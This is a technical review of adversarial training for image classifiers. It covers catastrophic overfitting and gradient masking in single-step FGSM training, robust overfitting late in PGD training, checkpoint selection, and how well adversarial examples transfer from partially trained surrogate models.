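FGSM's single full-size step works if the loss keeps rising along the way. Suppose instead that the loss rises by $4t(1-t)$, where $t$ is the distance moved as a fraction of the full step. The slope at the start is positive, so FGSM moves to $t=1$, where the loss is back to its starting value. PGD with steps a quarter as long reaches $t=0.5$ after two steps, where the loss has risen by 1, its maximum. The network therefore looks immune to FGSM, although a perturbation half the size fools it.

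Wong and colleagues saw signs of this in a collapsed network. PGD perturbations against it tended to change pixels by amounts between zero and the limit, whereas those against a network that had not collapsed mostly changed pixels by close to the limit. Researchers call the general problem gradient masking. Damaging perturbations still exist, but following the gradient no longer leads to them.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion measure how straight the loss surface is by comparing a model's input gradient at the clean input with its gradient at a random point nearby:

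$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y),\,\eta}\Big[\cos\big(\nabla_x L(w,x,y),\ \nabla_x L(w,x+\eta,y)\big)\Big]$$

Each coordinate of $\eta$ is drawn at random between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$. They also call this measure gradient alignment, but it compares one model's gradients at two inputs, whereas the cosine that governs transfer compares two models' gradients at the same input. A value of 1 means the gradient has the same direction everywhere within the perturbation limit, so a single step finds the best attack. In their ResNet-18, this local alignment was already 0.85 before any training, which is why FGSM training works at first. It fell from 0.95 to 0.05 during the epoch in which robustness collapsed.

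The same thing happened in a network with a single convolutional layer of four filters. One filter had become an edge detector, which amplifies fine noise, and had grown much stronger than the others. Setting this filter to zero raised the local alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks, Andriushchenko and Flammarion couldn't find individual filters that caused the problem.

Once FGSM stops producing harmful perturbations, training on FGSM examples is much like training on clean images. That would explain why clean accuracy rises and why nothing restores the robustness. Pan tested this by following a straight line from a moving average of the weights, which was still robust, to the collapsed weights. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its level along the whole path, while PGD-10 accuracy lost 69% to 77% of its value. This is hard to reconcile with Andriushchenko and Flammarion's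 run, where accuracy on FGSM examples doubled and the training loss should have fallen a lot. Part of the difference may come from Pan's strong label smoothing, which gives the wrong classes some weight in the target and so keeps the loss high even for correct answers.

Curvature may only partly explain the sudden loss of robustness. FGSM uses the correct label to compute the perturbation, so a network could learn to infer the label from the perturbation. This would also explain how Mądry and colleagues' FGSM-trained network could score higher on FGSM examples than on clean images. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) similarly treats the perturbation as a trigger, like the hidden pattern that makes a sabotaged network give a particular answer.

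### Random starts and straighter gradients

Wong and colleagues addressed this by starting FGSM from a random point inside the allowed region. Trained this way with a step of 8/255, the network reached 44.0% accuracy under PGD, and a step of 10/255 raised this to 46.1%. Training took 12 minutes, compared with 69 minutes for a PGD-7 network that reached 50.7%. With a step of 16/255, however, its accuracy fell to 0.0% again.

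They thought that random starts helped by making the training perturbations more varied. Plain FGSM changes every pixel by either $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$, so the network never trains on anything in between. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this explanation by training with PGD but setting every pixel of the final perturbation to $\pm\epsilon$. The network reached 50.6%, against 50.5% for ordinary PGD training, so the variety was evidently unnecessary.

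They argue that a random start helps because it makes the perturbation shorter, and a shorter step suffers less from curvature. For an input with $d$ coordinates and a step of size $\alpha$, the root-mean-square length of the perturbation is

$$\sqrt{d}\,\sqrt{\frac{\epsilon^2}{3} + \frac{\alpha^2}{2} - \frac{\alpha^3}{6\epsilon}}$$

A plain FGSM perturbation has length $\epsilon\sqrt{d}$. With Wong and colleagues' best step, $\alpha = 1.25\epsilon$, the formula gives 0.89 times that length, which matches an FGSM step of about 7/255. With $\alpha = 2\epsilon$, every pixel ends up at the limit wherever it started, so the perturbation is as long as in plain FGSM, and this is the setting where training collapsed. To test the effect of length directly, Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained with an FGSM step of 7/255 and no randomness. They got 45.4%, compared with 45.6% with a random start.

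A random start therefore only raises the $\epsilon$ at which FGSM training fails. Training worked up to $\epsilon = 9/255$ with a random start, compared with $6/255$ without one, but at $10/255$ robust accuracy was again zero. Training with two PGD steps also collapsed, though only at larger $\epsilon$.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion's regulariser, GradAlign, adds a penalty to the training loss that grows as the local alignment falls:

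$$\Omega = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y),\,\eta}\Big[1 - \cos\big(\nabla_x L(w,x,y),\ \nabla_x L(w,x+\eta,y)\big)\Big]$$

The GradAlign penalty depends only on the direction of the gradients, so the network can't reduce it just by making them smaller. With GradAlign, FGSM training didn't collapse even at $\epsilon = 32/255$, or when extended to 200 epochs. But minimising the penalty requires differentiating through the gradient, which made training about three times slower than plain FGSM.

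GradAlign doesn't prevent robust overfitting, the gradual loss of robustness late in training. Models trained with it for more than 30 epochs still ended up slightly less robust, so Andriushchenko and Flammarion treat robust overfitting and the sudden loss of robustness as separate problems.

### Training on attacks from other models

Three years earlier, *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) had reported the same failure in finished models. It examined Inception v3, an image classifier that an earlier team had trained on ImageNet with a single-step attack, a variant of FGSM that pushes the input towards the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability. The classifier got 22.0% of clean images wrong, and its error rate rose to only 26.6% when this attack was computed on its own weights at $\epsilon = 16/256$. The same attack computed on three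 undefended networks produced error rates of 35.2% to 36.3%.

The model's own attack was therefore too weak, but small gradients were not the cause. The model's gradients were longer on average than those of an undefended Inception v3 (0.17 against 0.10). When Tramèr and colleagues took a small random step before computing the gradient, the error rate rose from 26.6% to 64.8%. An attack with two gradient steps reached only 58.3%, so a random direction was a better first step than the model's own gradient.

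They attribute this to a loophole in the training objective, which only requires a low loss on the perturbation that the single-step attack finds. The network can achieve this by resisting strong perturbations, or by bending its loss surface so that the attack finds weak ones. The loophole exists because the same weights determine both how the network responds to a perturbation and which perturbation it trains on.

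Ensemble adversarial training removes part of this dependence. For each batch, Tramèr and colleagues computed the perturbations on either the network in training or one of a few fixed, already trained networks. The network in training can't weaken the perturbations computed on the fixed networks, because its updates don't change those networks' gradients.

They then tested the result with attacks from networks not used in training. The worst of these attacks caused a 40.8% error rate on the original single-step-trained Inception v3 and 34.0% on a version trained with two fixed networks. For the larger Inception ResNet v2, the rate fell from 34.5% to 27.0%. The improved Inception ResNet v2 had a 20.2% error rate on clean images and came first among 70 entries in a development round of a 2017 competition for defences against transferred attacks.

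The method failed against stronger attacks computed from the defended model's own weights. Multi-step attacks, and single-step attacks with a random start, caused about as many errors as before. Tramèr and colleagues replied that an attacker without access to the model can use such attacks only if they transfer, and at the time they transferred poorly. The defence therefore depends on how well attackers can make their attacks transfer. Most of the final competition entries built on the model after it became public, but the overall winner's accuracy still fell to 11.8% against some attacks.

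### Transfer tests from a collapsed checkpoint

A masked network is also a bad source of attacks. Tramèr and colleagues' results show this with an undefended Inception v3 as the target, which misclassified 22.0% of clean images:

| Source | Attack | Error rate on the source | Error rate on the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended Inception v4 | One step | 60.2% | 43.8% |
| Undefended Inception v4 | Random start, then one step | 70.5% | 42.6% |
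| Single-step-trained Inception v3 | One step | 26.6% | 36.4% |
| Single-step-trained Inception v3 | Random start, then one step | 64.8% | 26.7% |

Although the single-step-trained source has the same architecture as the target, its perturbations did less damage than those from Inception v4. Strengthening the attack with a random start more than doubled the error rate on the masked source, but lowered it on the target to less than five percentage points above the clean error rate. Those perturbations mostly exploited weaknesses that the target doesn't have.

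These models were trained separately, and nobody seems to have measured transfer between checkpoints just before and just after a collapse. But the same reasoning should apply to checkpoints. If perturbations from a collapsed checkpoint fail on an earlier one, this is poor evidence that the earlier checkpoint is robust, because the perturbations might fail on almost any network. Vivek and colleagues' results on early and late checkpoints are consistent with this.

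The transfer rate becomes almost meaningless after the collapse, because nearly all the images that count as fooling the source may be ones it misclassifies even without an attack. FGSM examples fooled Andriushchenko and Flammarion's collapsed network on 13.3% of images, while Wong and colleagues' collapsed network misclassified 14.8% of images with no attack.

Wong and colleagues detected this sudden loss of robustness by running PGD-5 on a single batch of training images at the end of each epoch, and stopped training when accuracy suddenly dropped. The check takes little compute, so someone testing transfer can run it on each source checkpoint, preferably with more steps, and discard any checkpoint that resists FGSM but not PGD.

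### Remedies up to 2026

*SORA* (2026) groups the later remedies into those that add randomness, those that add a penalty to the loss and those that adapt the attack step size. N-FGSM (2022) is one of the random methods. According to *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026), it uses stronger noise than Wong and colleagues did and omits the clipping. This should make the perturbations longer, so Andriushchenko and Flammarion's account of why noise helps can't be complete.

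*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that, before the collapse, perturbations of a few training images already lower the loss instead of raising it. Its regulariser, AAER, discourages such perturbations with little extra computation. According to *FastAT Benchmark* (2026), LIET removes label information during training, which makes sense if the perturbations reveal the label. NuAT penalises differences between a network's outputs on clean and perturbed images.

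Pan compares these methods under AutoAttack at $\epsilon = 8/255$, using results from *FastAT Benchmark* for all but the last row. Tiny-ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet. FGSM-PGI is the method that starts from a running combination of an image's past gradients.

| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 37.3% | 16.6% | 14.9% |
| FGSM with random start | 43.1% | 21.4% | 16.3% |
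| N-FGSM | 47.8% | 24.9% | 18.8% |
| GradAlign | 48.0% | 25.4% | 17.9% |
| N-AAER | 47.4% | 22.7% | 8.7% |
| FGSM-PGI | 49.9% | 26.3% | 19.6% |
| NuAT | 50.1% | 14.4% | 10.2% |
| LIET | 50.0% | 26.6% | 19.9% |
| PGD with weight averaging | 50.5% | 26.9% | 19.8% |
| Pan's method | 50.5% | 27.2% | 20.5% |

The best single-step methods now come close to PGD training with weight averaging. But the table understates how often runs collapse, because it reports each run's best checkpoint on validation images. Plain FGSM gets 37.3% on CIFAR-10 only because the selected checkpoint predates the collapse. A method that works on one dataset can also fail on another. NuAT is among the best on CIFAR-10 but far behind on the other two datasets. N-AAER averages 8.7% on Tiny-ImageNet with a standard deviation of 11.7 points, so at least one run must have failed almost completely. Pan co-wrote both the benchmark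 and LIET, so an independent comparison would be useful.

Pan's method penalises differences between clean and perturbed outputs. As a safeguard, it also resets the weights to their moving average if PGD-10 accuracy on validation images falls more than 8 points below its best value. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the safeguard and none of four collapsed with it, though it triggered in only one of those four. In that run, raising the threshold to 10 points delayed the reset by one epoch, and the network ended at 7.9% instead of 50.6%. Pan acknowledges that four runs without a collapse are compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%.

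The safeguard doesn't prevent the collapse in plain FGSM training, where the average eventually loses its robustness too. The method also takes 1.05 hours per run, compared with 0.7 to 0.8 hours for the strongest of the faster methods and about two hours for PGD training, so avoiding the collapse uses up a good part of the time that single-step training was meant to save.

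## Slow loss of robustness late in multi-step adversarial training

Training on a multi-step attack such as PGD largely avoids the sudden collapse, but the network usually becomes less robust towards the end of training. Rice, Wong and Kolter called this robust overfitting in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020). Accuracy under attack keeps rising on the training images, but on test images it peaks and then falls, even under the attack used in training. Running PGD on a batch of training images, which detects a sudden collapse, therefore can't detect robust overfitting.

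### The best and the last checkpoint

Rice and colleagues repeated Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment with a wide residual network, PGD-10 and $\epsilon = 8/255$. They trained for 200 epochs, starting at a learning rate of 0.1 and dividing it by ten at epochs 100 and 150. Robust accuracy jumped to its peak of 56.8% just after the first reduction, but averaged only 48.6% over the last five epochs.

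They found the same pattern on three other datasets, including SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. The table gives accuracy at the most robust checkpoint and the average over the last five epochs:

| Dataset | $\epsilon$ | Robust accuracy, best | Robust accuracy, last | Clean accuracy, best | Clean accuracy, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% | 89.8% | 90.0% |
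| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 86.1% | 86.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 52.7% | 54.1% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% | 63.0% | 49.5% |

Rice and colleagues continued training a robust ImageNet model released by others. Its robust accuracy fluctuated widely, with a standard deviation of 8.9 points over the last five epochs, and its clean accuracy also fell.

On CIFAR-10, robustness began to decline soon after the learning rate dropped. The decline doesn't require a drop, since on SVHN, where training started at a learning rate of 0.01, robustness began to fall before any drop. Smoother learning rate schedules made the decline smoother but didn't prevent it, and they lowered peak robustness. Wider networks reached higher peaks but also lost robustness afterwards.

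Which method looks best can therefore depend on when researchers stop training. The TRADES paper reported 56.6% robust accuracy under PGD-20, which people saw as a substantial improvement on ordinary PGD training. Its code stopped training after epoch 76, one epoch after the learning rate dropped. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end, robust accuracy peaked at 55.9% and finished at 49.4%. Ordinary PGD training reached 57.7% at its best checkpoint, with the same architecture and attack. They concluded that early stopping could match virtually all the gains reported for newer methods, although their direct comparison was with TRADES.

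Early stopping may also explain part of ATTA's lead over PGD-10 training. ATTA, Zheng and colleagues' method of reusing perturbations, used short training runs, while the PGD-10 baseline ended about as robust as Rice and colleagues' last checkpoint.

### Choosing a checkpoint

Clean accuracy can rise while robust accuracy falls because an image counts as correct if the right class scores highest, but counts as robust only if that class's lead over the others is too large for an attack to erase. Suppose an attack can reduce any lead by up to 1. If further training moves one image's lead from −0.1 to 0.1 and two other images' leads from 1.1 to 0.9, the network classifies one more clean image correctly but is robust on two fewer.

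Someone who chose the CIFAR-10 checkpoint by clean accuracy would therefore pick one of the less robust ones. Testing with adversarial examples generated on another model can also favor a less robust checkpoint. In *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a wide residual network's accuracy under PGD-100 on its own weights fell from 46.5% at the best checkpoint to 38.7% at the last. Its accuracy on PGD-100 examples generated on an ordinarily trained network rose from 76.4% to 79.5%. These transferred examples lowered each checkpoint's accuracy by less than four points compared with clean images, so this test mostly ranked the checkpoints by clean accuracy.

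The attack used to choose a checkpoint must also be of the kind that matters in use. Yan and colleagues trained a larger network against both $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_1$ perturbations (an $\ell_1$ limit caps the sum of the changes over all pixels). From the best checkpoint to the last, its accuracy fell from 40.0% to 37.9% under the $\ell_\infty$ attack and from 47.7% to 11.1% under the $\ell_1$ attack. They recommend choosing the checkpoint by validation accuracy against all the relevant attacks together.

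The checkpoint should be chosen using images outside the test set, because the checkpoint that scores highest on the test images does so partly by luck. Choosing this way loses little accuracy in practice. Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images to choose a checkpoint of a smaller network, a ResNet-18. The chosen checkpoint reached 53.1% robust accuracy on the test set, compared with 53.3% for the best checkpoint on that set. With 1,000 images, the sampling error is about 1.6 points, which is small enough to detect a fall of eight points.

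### Other optimisers and training objectives

Rice and colleagues trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard method for adversarial training. Yan and colleagues tested whether the decline also appears with Muon, a newer optimiser that evens out the size of each update across directions in a weight matrix. They also tried sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM). SAM moves the weights a short way in the direction that raises the loss and uses the gradient from there, so training favours regions where the loss is flat.

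They trained on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs at $\epsilon = 8/255$ and chose the best checkpoint on a small validation set. Robust accuracy below is under APGD, a version of PGD that adapts its step size. WRN stands for wide residual network, and ViT-B is a vision transformer:

| Network | Optimiser | Robust accuracy, best | Robust accuracy, last | Clean accuracy, best | Clean accuracy, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
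| ResNet-18 | SGD | 45.8% | 41.7% | 78.6% | 82.4% |
| ResNet-18 | Muon | 43.9% | 43.7% | 78.0% | 85.7% |
| WRN-34-10 | SGD | 44.1% | 37.2% | 80.0% | 82.5% |
| WRN-34-10 | Muon | 46.7% | 43.8% | 83.2% | 86.0% |
| WRN-34-10 | SAM | 46.1% | 46.2% | 80.5% | 81.8% |
| WRN-34-20 | SGD | 41.1% | 39.2% | 76.0% | 83.6% |
| WRN-34-20 | Muon | 46.6% | 46.8% | 82.1% | 87.4% |
| ViT-B | SGD | 31.0% | 26.2% | 64.7% | 71.6% |
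| ViT-B | Muon | 30.4% | 19.9% | 60.7% | 66.3% |
| ViT-B | SAM | 28.1% | 28.5% | 51.7% | 51.9% |

Muon doesn't always prevent robust overfitting, since the transformer trained with it lost more than ten points. But two of the three convolutional networks trained with Muon ended about as robust as they had been at their best, so the decline isn't inevitable. The study doesn't report how much results varied across repeated runs, which makes small differences hard to interpret.

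*Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* reports a more general fix. Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) attribute robust overfitting to what the training attack maximises. PGD usually raises the cross-entropy loss, which depends only on the probability that the network gives to the correct class, and a high loss doesn't guarantee a wrong answer. For example, with ten classes, a perturbation that leaves the correct class at 11% and every other class at 10% or less gives a loss of 2.2, although the answer is still correct. A perturbation that leaves the correct class at 49% and a wrong one at 51% makes the answer wrong but gives a loss of only 0.7. An attacker who maximises the loss would therefore choose the first perturbation, even though only the second causes an error.

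Their attack, BETA (best targeted attack), avoids this problem. For each wrong class, it searches for the perturbation that puts that class furthest ahead of the correct one, then uses the most successful of these perturbations. The network still trains on the cross-entropy loss, so the attacker and defender have different objectives, hence the "non-zero-sum game". BETA requires a separate attack for every wrong class.

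On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 trained with ten-step BETA scored 45.7% under PGD-10 at its best checkpoint and 45.4% at its last. With ordinary PGD-10 training, the score fell from 46.7% to 39.9%. Under APGD, the best checkpoints scored 44.3% and 44.4%, respectively. BETA nearly eliminated the late decline but didn't raise the peak, and stopping PGD-10 training early would have achieved much the same result with less computation.

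The paper's numbers don't support its explanation very well. If PGD-trained networks declined because PGD misses perturbations that BETA finds, they should decline more under BETA than under PGD. But from the best to the last checkpoint, the PGD-trained network lost 3.4 points under BETA and 6.8 under PGD-10, the attack used in its training. Under APGD it lost only 1.7 points, so the comparison also depends heavily on the attack. APGD is normally stronger than PGD-40, yet the last checkpoint scored higher under APGD (42.6% against 39.5%), so at least one of these attacks was probably not working at full strength.

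Robust overfitting also occurs in Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization, which trains a model on the worst distribution of data within a set distance of the training data. *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) attributes this mainly to the method not accounting for statistical error, the difference between a finite training set and the population it comes from.

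### Memorisation and sharp minima

The classical explanation for overfitting is memorisation. A network first learns general patterns. After that, it can reduce its training loss only by fitting individual images, including unusual and mislabelled ones, which distorts its predictions around other images. Adversarial training should be especially prone to this, because the network has to fit a whole region around each image. *Does Order Matter* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that robust learning can need much more labelled data than standard learning, even in simple models.

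Rice and colleagues' results give the memorisation explanation some support. Early stopping reduced overfitting more than penalising large weights or using two forms of data augmentation, cutout (which hides part of each image) and mixup (which blends pairs of images). But adding 500,000 images labelled by an ordinary classifier made the overfitting much milder. The best checkpoint then reached 59.8% robust accuracy, compared with an average of 52.9% at the end of training. Rice and colleagues attribute this gap mainly to wide fluctuations in accuracy.

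Another explanation is that late training settles in a sharp minimum, where small changes to the weights raise the loss a lot, and that such solutions work less well on new images. This fits Yan and colleagues' results on WRN-34-10, where SAM prevented the decline and ended two points above SGD's best checkpoint. On the transformer, however, SAM reached only 51.9% clean accuracy, 20 points below SGD, so it may have avoided overfitting by fitting the data less closely. The networks that kept their robustness with BETA or Muon also show that training can prevent the decline without aiming for flatness.

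*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* lists extra adversarial examples, smoothed labels and adversarial perturbation of the weights as remedies for the slow loss of robustness. Extra examples and smoothed labels should reduce memorisation, and weight perturbation should favour flat minima, but all of them also make the training data harder to fit. The remedies therefore don't establish what causes the loss.

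### Features shared between classes

Wei, Guo and Wang (2025) give a more specific account in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*. They propose that a network first learns features that several classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks, and later stops using them. A wheel raises the score for "truck" even when the picture shows a car. Since each training label is a single class, relying on wheels limits how far the network can reduce its training loss. But wheels also help to tell a car from a frog, so a network that doesn't use them is easier to fool.

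To measure this, Wei and colleagues used the fact that the last layer computes each class's score as a weighted sum of features. For every class $i$, they recorded how much each feature contributed to the score, averaged over attacked test images of that class. This gives a vector $A_i$. They then added up the positive cosines between the vectors of different classes and called the result class attribution similarity, or CAS:

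$$\mathrm{CAS} = \sum_{i \neq j} \max\big(\cos(A_i, A_j),\ 0\big)$$

With ten classes there are 90 terms, so the highest possible value is 90. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, and at $\epsilon = 8/255$ its robust accuracy peaked at epoch 108. They also trained with larger perturbations:

| $\epsilon$ in training | CAS, epoch 10 | CAS, best | CAS, last | Robust accuracy, epoch 10 | Robust accuracy, best | Robust accuracy, last |
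|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 16.7 | 25.6 | 9.0 | 36.9% | 47.8% | 42.5% |
| 12/255 | 15.6 | 18.9 | 8.7 | 29.8% | 38.7% | 34.1% |
| 16/255 | 14.4 | 17.5 | 8.4 | 23.8% | 31.3% | 28.1% |

At $\epsilon = 8/255$, the average similarity between two classes fell from 0.28 at the best checkpoint to 0.10 at the last. CAS also fell on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, under an $\ell_2$ limit, and in a vision transformer. It hardly changed at $\epsilon = 2/255$, where there was little robust overfitting, or with knowledge distillation, which reduces robust overfitting by training the network on another network's predicted probabilities as well as the labels.

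Wei and colleagues also looked at attacked images that the best checkpoint classified correctly and the last one didn't. In one picture of a car, the best checkpoint used most of the car, including a wheel, while the last one used only the roof. The paper shows only a few such images, so they illustrate the difference but are weak evidence for it.

The fall in CAS is large and appears in many settings, but something else may cause both it and the loss of robustness. In every row of the table, the last checkpoint is more robust than the one at epoch 10 despite a much lower CAS, so CAS alone doesn't determine robustness. A network that memorises its training images may also learn to separate the classes more sharply, which would lower CAS. Results from knowledge distillation don't show whether the fall in CAS or memorisation is responsible, because soft labels also discourage memorisation.

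Wei and colleagues' theory has a gap as well. In their linear model, each of three classes has one feature of its own, with weight $w_1$, and shares one feature with each of the other classes, with weight $w_2$. A feature has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ in the classes that have it, and is zero otherwise. Under the worst attack of size $\epsilon$, the correct class leads one of its rivals by

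$$w_1(x_E - 2\epsilon) + w_2(x_C - 2\epsilon)$$

where $x_E$ is its own feature and $x_C$ is the one it shares with the remaining class. They prove that training sets $w_2$ to zero once $\epsilon$ passes a threshold. They also prove that raising $w_2$, up to $w_1$, always makes the correct class more likely to beat a given rival, because some of the noise in the two features cancels out.

But a classifier has to beat both rivals at once. With $\mu = 1$, $\sigma = 0.5$ and $\epsilon = 0.4$ (above the threshold of about 0.36), raising $w_2$ from zero to $w_1$ increases the chance of beating one given rival from 66% to 71%, but lowers the chance of beating both from 66% to 57%. In this case, it is better to drop the shared features. The model also doesn't include stages of training, so it can't explain why a network would learn these features first and drop them later.

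### Would attacks carry over between the two checkpoints?

Nobody seems to have tested whether adversarial examples transfer between the best and last checkpoints of a run, but Rice and colleagues' results imply a limit on transfer from the last to the best. PGD fooled the last CIFAR-10 checkpoint on 51.4% of test images and the best one on 43.2%. If no other attack does better against the best checkpoint, at most 84% (43.2/51.4) of the perturbations that fool the last checkpoint can also fool the best one. The results imply no such limit in the other direction, because the last checkpoint is easier to fool.

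If memorisation causes the loss of robustness, the last checkpoint's new weaknesses should be specific to how it fitted its training images, and attacks that exploit them should mostly fail on the best checkpoint. Perturbations made on the best checkpoint should often fail against the last checkpoint on training images, which it has learned to classify correctly under attack, but should still work on test images.

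The account based on shared features predicts a similar asymmetry, at least in the linear model. Let the best checkpoint have $w_2 = w_1$ and the last one $w_2 = 0$. Under an $\ell_\infty$ limit, an attack on the best checkpoint changes every relevant feature by $\epsilon$, including those the last checkpoint still uses, so it damages the last checkpoint as much as that checkpoint's own attack does. An attack on the last checkpoint doesn't change the shared features, which are weighted by $w_2$, so it does only half the possible damage to the best one. Under an $\ell_2$ limit, the asymmetry disappears, because an attack on the best checkpoint uses part of the allowed perturbation on features the last one doesn't use. In either direction, 71% of the damage transfers.

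Sharp minima don't indicate a particular direction for transfer, because sharpness describes how the loss changes with the weights, whereas transfer depends on how the loss changes with the input.

Gupta and colleagues' experiment is some indirect evidence that attacks on the best checkpoint would often fool the last one. The perturbations that worked well on their final model were generated after the first drop in the learning rate, and Rice and colleagues' best CIFAR-10 checkpoint also came after that drop.

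## Attacks crafted on half-trained models

An attacker who can't inspect a target model can train a surrogate and attack that instead. With ordinary image classifiers, a checkpoint from partway through the surrogate's training is often a better source of adversarial examples than the finished network. The surrogates in these experiments were mostly trained on clean images only, and the targets came from separate training runs, so the results are only indirect evidence about transfer within an adversarial training run.

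### Which epoch makes the best source

Miller and Vosoughi trained five kinds of network on CIFAR-10 for 90 epochs, dividing the learning rate by ten at epochs 30 and 60. They crafted adversarial examples on the saved checkpoints at $\epsilon = 0.05$ (about 13/255) and tested them on fully trained networks from other runs. The examples that transferred best came from checkpoints around epochs 30 to 35 or 60 to 65, depending on the run. They define the fully trained network as the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, which fell between epochs 80 and 89.

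The table shows the accuracy that five targets kept under an attack of 20 small FGSM steps on a ResNet18, so lower numbers mean better transfer:

| Target | Half-trained source | Fully trained source |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 2.2% | 22.4% |
| SENet18 | 2.8% | 24.4% |
| MobileNetV2 | 2.8% | 22.4% |
| GoogLeNet | 5.6% | 35.4% |
| DenseNet121 | 2.1% | 21.6% |

Random guessing would score 10%, so attacks from the half-trained source pushed every target's accuracy below chance. A half-trained source can therefore do more damage to ordinary networks than an independent copy of the target, which Mądry and colleagues considered the likely worst case for a defender. This can happen even when the source's architecture differs from the target's.

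The effect is less reliable on ImageNet. Stopping a DenseNet121 source's training early lowered a ResNet18's accuracy under attack from 17.1% to 5.3%, but half-trained MobileNetV2 sources did no better than fully trained ones. On CIFAR-10, the effect was also weaker when Miller and Vosoughi trained the source with Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size separately for each weight.

In *Going Further*, Gubri, Cordy and Le Traon (2023) measured transfer more cleanly by attacking only images that all their targets classified correctly and counting how many each target then got wrong at $\epsilon = 4/255$. Their surrogate was a ResNet-50, with ten targets on CIFAR-10 and ten on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, they trained the surrogate for 150 epochs and lowered the learning rate at epochs 50 and 100. Every target was most vulnerable to attacks crafted on a checkpoint from epochs 51 to 55. After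 that, transfer fell even though the surrogate's accuracy on clean images rose.

On ImageNet, attack success showed the same decline against eight of the ten targets. Against the other two, both vision transformers, it levelled off at a low rate. The effect on ImageNet was also small. Attacks crafted on the best checkpoint fooled the targets on 20.0% of images and those crafted on the finished network on 17.8%, compared with 70.2% and 56.1% on CIFAR-10.

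The best moment to craft transferable attacks depends on the learning rate, not the number of epochs, so "half-trained" is a slightly misleading name. Gubri and colleagues trained five more surrogates on CIFAR-10 and lowered the learning rate only once in each, at epoch 25, 50, 75, 100 or 125. Transfer peaked just after the drop every time, but the peak was less pronounced at epoch 25, when the network was still in its initial phase of fast learning. With a constant learning rate, transfer levelled off without peaking.

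This complicates another of Miller and Vosoughi's findings, that half-trained sources have no advantage when attacks are transferred between robust networks. They trained their robust networks with a cyclic learning rate, which has no sudden drops, and this may partly explain the finding. In Rice and colleagues' adversarial training, robust accuracy also peaked just after a drop in the learning rate and then declined. Nobody seems to have tested whether the two declines have a common cause.

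### Robust features or flat minima

Several researchers had attributed the advantage of early checkpoints to the kind of features a network learns. A robust feature is a pattern in the image that helps to predict the class even after a small perturbation. A non-robust feature also helps to predict the class, but a small perturbation can reverse it. On this account, networks learn mostly robust features first and non-robust ones later. Attacks on robust features require a larger or different kind of perturbation, and they are supposed to transfer better because non-robust features are more brittle.

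Gubri and colleagues tested whether networks learn robust features first. They trained surrogates on altered versions of CIFAR-10, some containing mostly robust features and others mostly non-robust ones, and used them to attack ordinary targets. If the hypothesis were right, attacks from surrogates trained on non-robust features should transfer better as training goes on, while attacks from those trained on robust features should transfer worse. Instead, transfer from both kinds of surrogate peaked between epochs 50 and 100 and then declined.

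They then reversed the experiment, using an ordinary surrogate against targets trained on the altered data. Attacks from the same surrogate epoch worked best against all four targets, one of which relied on robust features and three on non-robust ones. If late checkpoints had shifted towards non-robust features, they should have become better at attacking those three.

A shift between the two kinds of feature therefore can't be the main cause of the decline, though the tests don't rule out that such a shift happens. Gubri and colleagues treat transfer as a measure of how similar two networks' features are, but transfer also depends on how curved the source's loss surface is. If growing curvature weakened every attack made on a late checkpoint, both curves would fall even while the mix of features changed.

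Their own explanation is the flatness of the loss around the network's weights. They measured sharpness with the Hessian of the loss with respect to the weights, using its largest eigenvalue for the sharpest direction and its trace for the total over all directions. Both fell abruptly after each drop in the learning rate, just as transfer peaked. Sharpness then slowly rose again while transfer declined.

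Gubri and colleagues describe the loss surface as a valley. At a high learning rate, each update overshoots and the weights bounce from one side to the other. A lower learning rate lets them descend towards the bottom. With further training, the weights end up in a deep, narrow hole, where the network's features are so specific to that training run that attacks on them don't work on other models.

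Better evidence comes from changing the sharpness directly. The optimiser SAM favours flat regions, and its setting $\rho$ controls how large those regions should be. Gubri and colleagues used a much larger $\rho$ than usual (the paper gives both 0.3 and 0.4, against the standard 0.05). The table compares ResNet-50 surrogates by their average success over ten targets at $\epsilon = 4/255$:

| Surrogate training | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 |
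|---|---|---|
| SGD, fully trained | 17.8% | 56.1% |
| SGD, best checkpoint | 20.0% | 70.2% |
| Weight averaging | 20.8% | 60.3% |
| Slight adversarial training | 49.7% | 62.5% |
| SAM with large $\rho$ | 48.8% | 85.5% |

The SAM surrogates transferred best at the end of training, so an attacker who uses SAM doesn't need to stop early. Higher accuracy doesn't explain their advantage, since on ImageNet a ResNet-18 trained with the large $\rho$ classified 67.9% of clean images correctly, compared with 69.8% for SGD. Penalising large weights more strongly didn't improve transfer, so not every form of regularisation gives this benefit.

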